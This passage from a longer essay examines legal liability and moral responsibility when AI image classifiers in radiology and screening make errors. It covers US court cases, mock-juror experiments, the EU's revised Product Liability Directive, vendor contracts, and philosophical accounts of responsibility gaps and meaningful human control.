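Court decisions about other software give some guidance. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 American court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some outside medicine. The case closest to a wrong all-clear is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023). A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", the physicians relied on that result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result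 or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement left the final decision to the physicians.

The same human review that regulators treat as a safeguard thus helped a developer avoid a claim. Other courts have been less favourable to developers. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The patient could point to a specific design flaw, but Mello and Guha found that claims tend to fail when patients can show only that software made an error and not how or why. The how and why are particularly hard to show for a classifier that nobody fully understands.

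American courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product. Product liability law was written mainly for physical goods, and it requires a patient to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Many courts have instead viewed medical software as a service to the physician, who makes the decision. Where the law does apply, patients in most states must also describe a reasonable, safer design. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, an outlook for 2026, still finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

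Federal law blocks some of these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state-law claims about the safety of a device that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims about a device that the FDA cleared because it was substantially equivalent to an older one. By 2024 nearly all AI devices on the US market had come through this easier route, so *Riegel* does not protect most of their manufacturers.

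Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* describes two ongoing lawsuits that involve AI more directly. They concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the nose and sinuses. Its manufacturer, Acclarent, announced AI features for it in 2021. Two patients had strokes after injuries to the carotid artery, and one says the system showed the surgeon the wrong position. The company's owner denies that any evidence links the AI to the injuries. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over blacked-out parts of documents, but it did not decide who was at fault. Such documents may show what a manufacturer knew about its product's errors.

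### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

Without real verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published the main experiment with radiologists in 2025, as *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about a missed cancer. The radiologist's error was the same in every version of a case, but the researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. The table gives the share who found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

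| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of participants who blamed the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. Some of this increase is reasonable, because a warning gives the radiologist more reason to look again, and the AI's success suggests that the bleed was visible. In *Fault Lines* by Garris (2025), Bernstein offers a less charitable explanation, that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect".

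In the brain-bleed case, the whole increase disappeared when people learned that half of the AI's flags were false. Disclosing the error rates made less difference in the cancer case, where the reductions of six or seven points could be due to chance because each group had only about 136 people. The experiment used two figures that help the radiologist. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer would also choose which figures to present, and might tell the jury that the AI finds 90% of bleeds.

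In the hypothetical screening group of 10,000 women, 90% of the flags are false. A radiologist sued for rejecting a flag would have a strong reason to show the jury how often flags are false, and a department that knows the error rates at its own threshold could supply that figure.

The same research group then tested whether the order of reading matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026) reused the brain-bleed case with 282 new participants. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist reported no bleeding. In one, she read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it first without AI, then again with the flag, and kept her opinion.

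When the radiologist read the image once, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) found that she had failed in her duty, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she read it twice. In the earlier experiment, 56% blamed a radiologist who worked without AI, so reading twice may remove most of the extra blame, although the two experiments used different participants.

This gives radiologists a legal reason to read first, in addition to the modest clinical ones. Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that the second reading takes more time. The protection also has little to do with accuracy, because the radiologist who read twice missed the same bleed both times. Participants may have seen the second reading as a sign of care, or thought that a bleed she missed twice must have been hard to see. The experiment did not investigate their reasons.

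### Judges of treatment decisions

Experiments on treatment point in a similar direction. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested Price, Gerke and Cohen's drug-dose example on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated it with Americans and added two German groups. The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on the opinions of independent, court-appointed medical experts. The patient always came to harm, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision.

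| Care the physician gave | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as AI advised | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard, against AI advice | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Unusual, as AI advised | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Unusual, against AI advice | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

All three groups gave the lowest rating to the physician who rejected the AI's advice in order to give unusual care. Participants did not judge the physician much more harshly for following unusual advice than for rejecting it. This conflicts with the prediction that the law will punish doctors who depart from standard care on an AI's advice, and Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI.

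This result raises a concern for oversight, because if the AI's support makes the same decision look more reasonable, an unsure doctor has a reason to side with the AI even when she would otherwise have trusted her own judgement. The difference was small, though, and the German physicians came from four university hospitals, so they may lack the experience of court-appointed experts.

### The incentive to accept a flag

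If a radiologist wrongly rejects an AI's flag, she has missed a disease that the AI found, and jurors seem to judge this more severely than any other kind of miss. If she accepts a flag she doubts and it turns out to be false, a healthy patient has unnecessary tests but will probably never sue. Grayson Baird, who took part in both experiments with radiologists, describes the first risk in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that the resulting caution causes patients anxiety and further tests, and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

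The rule for weighing errors can show how large this effect might be. A radiologist who counts a missed cancer as being as bad as 20 needless recalls should dismiss flags with less than about a 4.8% chance of cancer. If fear of a lawsuit makes her count it as 40, she will dismiss only those below about 2.4%. If 100 women have flags that each carry a 3% chance of cancer, she will then recall them all, making about 97 needless recalls to find about three cancers. By her original standard, those recalls do more harm than good.

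The experiments are better evidence of the direction of this incentive than of its size. Participants read a short description without seeing the scan, hearing experts disagree about whether the bleed was visible, or discussing the case with other jurors. They also judged only the duty of care, while a real patient must also prove causation. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the percentages. None of the experiments about radiologists tested a case in which the radiologist gave up her own correct finding to agree with the AI, so they don't show whether jurors would excuse her.

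Radiologists' beliefs about juries also affect their behaviour, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. This may be why radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong AI results somewhat more often when those results would be kept on file.

### New EU rules for defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier for patients to prove claims against manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

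The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a scanner or through the cloud, and its preamble names AI systems as an example. A manufacturer is liable for injury from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The missed bleed alone would not prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a classifier that never misses. The patient might succeed if the classifier missed far more bleeds than its instructions stated, or if it worked poorly on scans from a common type of machine and the manufacturer had given no warning.

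If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This evidence might include test results for small bleeds or reports of similar misses at other hospitals. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

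If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or the causal link after disclosure, she only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The rule helps with the problem that defeated many of the American claims, since a patient could win without explaining exactly how the classifier reached its answer.

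Once the AI Act's human oversight duties in Article 14 apply to medical devices, they could strengthen patients' claims against manufacturers. If a manufacturer designed a classifier in breach of those duties, a patient could ask the court to presume that the classifier was defective.

The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift responsibility to the radiologist. If a defect in the classifier and an error by the radiologist together caused the injury, the manufacturer is still liable to the patient for the whole injury, although it may be able to recover a share from the radiologist or the hospital under national law. A contract can't remove the patient's rights against the manufacturer. A licence like the one in *Sampson*, which left the final decision to physicians, would therefore not defeat her claim in the EU if she could prove a defect.

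Manufacturers can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, though countries may restrict this defence. Showing that the product was safe when sold is no defence if a later update under the manufacturer's control made it defective, or if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe. This matters for classifiers because their performance can change with a new version or a new scanner. Patients normally have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their rights expire ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

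National law still governs negligence claims against radiologists and hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants prove fault in cases involving AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal may make little difference in the case of the missed bleed, because the proposal's preamble excluded injuries caused by a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice, as most image classifiers do.

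The UK is having a similar debate. In Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026), the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, warns that British law allows courts to hold doctors fully liable for harm from an AI's mistake, such as missing a lung tumour on an X-ray. The society wants the government to classify AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers would share the liability. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

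### Contracts and insurance

Hospitals and vendors can agree in advance who will pay by signing an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. The patient can still sue whichever party is liable to her, and the clause determines who bears the cost afterwards. Mello and Guha recommend that vendors pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by careless installation or misuse. They also suggest that contracts require vendors to carry a minimum level of insurance and disclose how they validated the model.

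A missed bleed would not always fit this division. If the AI missed it because the hospital had raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, the vendor could call this misuse, and the hospital could reply that the software allowed the setting. Agreeing in the contract who may change the threshold and who must monitor the results would prevent some of these disputes.

Mello and Guha thought in 2024 that hospitals were in a good position to negotiate because many vendors were competing for their business. But Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the juror experiments, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that software companies will have more bargaining power and will probably be better able to protect themselves from liability. A large hospital system may get better terms than a small practice that has to accept a standard licence.

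Some vendors accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, whose system IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, carries malpractice insurance for it and assumes liability for injuries it causes. Accepting liability is easier to justify for IDx-DR than for most classifiers because the system gives a diagnosis without a specialist reading the image. If a classifier only advises, its vendor can more easily argue that the radiologist should have caught the error.

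A hospital's willingness to buy AI depends on its share of the liability as well as on how many injuries the AI prevents. Suppose errors injure 30 patients a year and the hospital pays compensation for 10 of them, but the contract for the AI would make it pay for two thirds of any injuries. If the AI reduces injuries to 12, the hospital pays for 8 and is better off. If the AI reduces them only to 18, the hospital pays for 12 and is worse off, even though 12 fewer patients are injured. Insurers could also influence the decision by requiring evidence of how well a classifier works before they agree to cover it.

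## Is it fair to hold the clinician responsible?

Liability determines who pays for an injury, not who deserves blame for it. Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she knew enough about what she was doing and had enough control over it. Knowledge and control come in degrees, and AI advice affects both.

Responsibility also has more than one meaning. It can mean that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is rightly a target of resentment, censure or praise, a distinction Matthias (2004) draws in *The responsibility gap*. A radiologist can owe a patient an explanation of a report without deserving blame for it.

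### Knowledge and control

Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram that the AI has tagged "normal". She looks at it for 16 seconds, the median for tagged examinations in the German screening study, and signs it off. A year later the patient has cancer, and an expert can see a mass on the old images. The hospital never told the radiologist how often the tag is wrong there.

The clinician knew that classifiers miss some cancers, and she could see the whole image. But she did not know the AI's error rate at her site, which cancers it tends to miss, or why it had given this mammogram a low score. Her ignorance excuses her only if she could not reasonably have found these things out. She is partly at fault if the hospital had the figures and she never asked for them, but if nobody had collected them, she could not have known.

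She also had some control, since she could have recalled the woman. But other people had chosen the threshold, put the tag on her screen before she saw the image, and decided how many examinations she would read that day. Reading a hundred tagged mammograms at 30 seconds each, the German median for examinations without any AI message, takes 50 minutes instead of 27. She could probably find the extra 23 minutes on one day, but not every day if her schedule doesn't allow for them.

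Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. This radiologist can challenge the output and intervene, but knows little about the system and has little time to assess its output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires knowledge and the ability to intervene, but does not mention reading time.

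### When nobody seems responsible

Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and by using it she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for neural networks, because their makers train them on examples and cannot tell by inspecting them what they have learned. Machines that keep learning in use are even less predictable. Neither the maker nor the operator then has enough control to be held responsible, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

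One of Matthias's examples is an image classifier that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its developers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. If a healthy patient gets a false diagnosis, the programmer can say that he chose the less dangerous error and that everyone knew the machine's limits. Matthias considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because the system was meant for places without an expert, and he writes that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available for every one.

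Breast screening has adopted the solution he dismissed. His objection still has some force there, because a radiologist who checked every tagged mammogram as if it had no tag would save no time. A department that buys AI to save reading time is counting on her to check less thoroughly than she would alone.

The gap looks narrower for today's image classifiers than for the machines that worried Matthias most. A commercial classifier usually stays the same between software updates, so its makers can measure its error rate before selling it. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic cannot rule out a particular error and so does not settle who is responsible. He is right that nobody could have predicted which woman's cancer the AI would miss. But a manufacturer that knows its classifier misses one cancer in ten, and a hospital that decides to use it anyway, can be held responsible for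 accepting that rate. Drug companies are likewise held responsible for known side effects, even though they don't know which patients will suffer them.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and adds that a gap need not be a problem. Matthias himself describes a harmless one. If a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. A public fund could compensate a patient on the same principle.

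### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, discusses the opposite mistake of finding someone to blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in planes that pilots mainly monitor. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. American news reports focused on the pilots,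 although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. Under its certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly. A classifier that misses one cancer in ten may also be working as specified, and when it misses one, the radiologist is the only part of the system that seems to have failed.

Elish compares accidents by what the operators knew and could do. Technicians using the Therac-25, a radiation machine with faulty software, could not tell that it had given patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators knew something was wrong, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The Air France pilots had enough information to save the plane but were in a poor position to use it.

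A radiologist who overlooks a visible mass that the AI has cleared is most like the pilots. She is better informed than the reactor operators, because she sees the image itself and they had only a misleading instrument. A radiologist who misses a cancer that left no visible trace is like the Therac-25 technicians and deserves no blame.

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's. The mock-juror experiments have a similar limitation, since they can't show how people would have divided the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer.

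### What would count as real control?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control requires more than a person who can press a button. They set two conditions. "Tracking" requires the whole system, including the people and rules around the machine, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

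The biased model that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older fails the tracking condition, because it responds to the patient's age and not to the lungs. A system with a badly chosen threshold can fail it too. If a screening programme judges a missed cancer to be as bad as 20 needless recalls, but somebody set the threshold just to keep the workload down, the system is responding to the wrong reason.

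Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. The radiologist knows she will have to answer for her report but doesn't know the AI's error rate. The developer knows the test results but may never learn how the classifier performs at that hospital, and doesn't expect to answer for an individual patient. The hospital could fix this by measuring the AI's performance locally and making a named physician responsible for it. On this account, mammograms that no radiologist reads could be under meaningful control if that physician understood and monitored the system, whereas a radiologist who clicks through a list of "normal" tags might have no meaningful control over any of them.

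### Disagreeing with a system that can't argue back

A colleague who disagrees with a radiologist can point to the edge of a mass and explain why it worries him, whereas a classifier gives only a score. Grote and Berens, in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020), relate this to peer disagreement, the philosophical problem of what to believe when someone as competent and well informed as you reaches a different conclusion. A common answer is that you should both become less confident. But a clinician can't easily tell whether an opaque system is as competent as she is, more competent, or mistaken about this patient. Grote and Berens argue that this uncertainty can undermine her authority, and worry that she will defer to the system to protect herself.

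It does not help her much to know that the AI is usually right, because most of its flags in screening are still false.

Kempt and Nagel propose a rule for such cases in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022). The physician makes a diagnosis and the AI provides a second opinion. If the two agree, she can go ahead, and if they disagree, another physician has to give an opinion. She remains responsible, but she no longer has to choose alone between her own diagnosis and the AI's. The rule need not add much work. In the German study, sending every rejected alert to a colleague would have required an extra opinion on fewer than one in 200 examinations.

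However, the rule only works if the physician forms her opinion first. A radiologist who reads without AI might find some of the cancers that the AI misses, and a colleague would then look at those images too. If she sees the AI's "normal" tags first and accepts them, there is no disagreement, so no colleague checks the images.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that a physician can be justified in believing an algorithm's result without knowing how it was reached, if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable. Such evidence includes checks on the software, tests of how stable its results are, expert knowledge, and the algorithm's record of successes and failures. They think this evidence does not by itself justify acting on the result. The physician still has to consider what would be good for the patient.

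Their argument supports the radiologist only if somebody has this evidence. Without a local error rate, she has no record of how the AI performs on her hospital's patients and machines, and the two London screening services suggest that figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute. She may reasonably assume that her hospital has checked. If it hasn't, the hospital is largely responsible for the resulting mistake.

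### The case for keeping responsibility with the clinician

Patients need someone who can answer them. A woman whose cancer was missed can ask the radiologist what they saw, and may get an explanation and an apology. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, a study of focus groups, observes that clinical judgement is not always reliable, but that the clinician remains accountable for it, whereas an AI cannot be accountable for its output. Good records make it easier for clinicians to answer patients. *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (Rattan, 2025) presents a framework from Medical Protection, the doctors' defence organisation, that includes documenting decisions made with AI.

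Physicians' organisations want to keep this role. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society hold that physicians are ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals and circumstances. This argument is stronger for treatment decisions than for screening, where the radiologist usually doesn't meet the woman and judges only her images.

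Clinicians also rely on many tests they can't inspect. A family doctor who receives a blood result does not know how the analyser produced it, and nobody thinks this relieves her of responsibility for her patient. But if the result is wrong and she acts on it sensibly, the laboratory is responsible for the error, while she is responsible for ordering the right test and questioning a result that makes no sense. The comparison therefore supports dividing responsibility, and it is fair to treat a radiologist like the family doctor only if someone else is responsible for the classifier's errors, as the laboratory is for errors in the blood test.

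Holding clinicians accountable might also make them more attentive. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) list greater accountability as one way to reduce complacency about automation, along with better working conditions and less mental demand. But AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs, and may miss its few mistakes. Fear of blame is unlikely to keep someone alert for such rare errors. It may also make radiologists more likely to accept false alarms, as the experiment with saved AI results suggested. It would probably work better to hold radiologists accountable for how they read, for example whether they look at the image before the AI's answer, since they can control that every time.

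### The case for sharing it

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst. An AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If she overrides it and the AI turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and she may be liable for it.

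Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. This reliance assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can also reliably catch the errors of complex systems, which the experiments with wrong advice give good reason to doubt. In *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce the clinician's review to a cursory approval.

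The thyroid example is not the best one for their case, though. The endocrinologist has examined the patient herself, can explain her reasons, and could repeat the scan in a few months. It still seems unfair that only one of her two choices brings extra work and legal risk. A radiologist in a screening programme faces a similar imbalance when she rejects a flag, and she also lacks the endocrinologist's time and contact with the patient.

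Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep a clinician in the loop. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises device makers, calls the arrangement a crutch that lets manufacturers move risk from the product to its users. It adds that they often don't make clear whether the clinician should rely on the output or assess the case independently. Janhonen and colleagues call the result "decision substitution". A vendor sells a tool as decision support, but the tool has in effect made the decision if no clinician could assess its recommendation in the time available.

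The consultancy Hardian Health would like some manufacturers to claim openly that clinicians can rely on their products. It gives the example of its client Oxipit, whose software reports normal chest X-rays on its own while people regularly audit a sample. Hardian Health has an interest in promoting such products, but a manufacturer that tells doctors to rely on its software would find it harder to blame a doctor who did.

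AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the US medical informatics association, divide human oversight into four "loops".

| Loop | What people do in it |
|---|---|
| Design | Clinicians and patients help to design and refine the tool |
| Clinical | The clinician receives the output and accepts, changes or overrides it |
| Governance | The organisation decides which tools to use, on what evidence and with what trade-offs |
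| Learning | Someone monitors performance, manages updates and takes responsibility when the model changes |

AMIA says that a clinician checking the output is not enough, and that organisations have to be accountable too. It also wants AI tools to have labels that list indications and contraindications, as drug labels do. A radiologist could learn from such a label which cancers a classifier tends to miss.

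The proposals have two weaknesses. First, AMIA wants the strictest regulation for autonomous systems and says that tools with a clinician in the loop are generally seen as less risky. This is close to the assumption that Toro-Tobon and colleagues reject. If radiologists catch few of a classifier's misses, their supervision makes it only slightly safer. Second, AMIA asks policymakers to clarify who is accountable and liable but does not propose how to divide accountability and liability.

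Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, an opinion article, proposes dividing responsibility among developers, health systems and clinicians. Developers would be responsible for the AI's design, performance claims, known limitations and disclosing updates. Health systems would be responsible for testing it locally, fitting it into the workflow and training staff. Clinicians would be responsible for using it appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and documenting when they rely on it or override it. This division seems broadly right, because each party is responsible for what it is best able to know and change.

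Sharing responsibility can make things worse for the patient if everyone she asks refers her to someone else. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* lists five parties that may bear responsibility: the clinician, the institution, the software vendor, the data curator and the model developer. One remedy would be for the hospital to deal with the patient and settle with the others afterwards. Blaming one party does not necessarily excuse another. A hospital that schedules too many examinations is at fault, but so is a radiologist who signs a report without looking at the image.

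### Sixteen seconds and no error rate

Whether the radiologist who signed off the tagged mammogram deserves blame depends on why she missed the cancer.

| Why she missed it | Who could have known and acted |
|---|---|
| The mass was obvious at a glance | The radiologist |
| She would have seen it in 30 seconds, but the schedule allowed only 16 | Mainly the hospital |
| A new mammography machine had changed the AI's scores, and nobody was monitoring them | The hospital, and the developer if its instructions did not call for monitoring |
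| The AI often missed this type of cancer, and the developer knew but did not say so | Mainly the developer |
| Careful radiologists often miss such cancers, and the AI performed as described | Nobody |

In all five cases, she should be able to explain what she saw, and the patient is entitled to ask. Blaming her alone is fair only in the first. In the second and third, she may share the blame if she knew about the problem and said nothing. If she asked for the error rate or reported that the list was too long, and the hospital did nothing, the hospital bears more of the responsibility. A junior radiologist may not be able to do more than ask or report.

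If the hospital keeps no log that would distinguish these cases, the radiologist will probably get the blame by default, because her name on the report may be the only clear fact.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes two proposals by the legal scholar Price. For now, hospitals and regulators should give clinicians who oversee AI clear and limited roles, with training and continuing support. In the long term, they should evaluate AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision. In screening, a limited role could mean that the radiologist reads each image before seeing the AI's answer, reports what she sees and refers disagreements to a colleague, while others are responsible for setting the AI's threshold and monitoring it. It would be fair to hold her responsible for her tasks if she has time to do them. If the hospital can't give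 her the time, it should stop counting her signature as a safeguard and find out whether the AI is safe enough to use without her.
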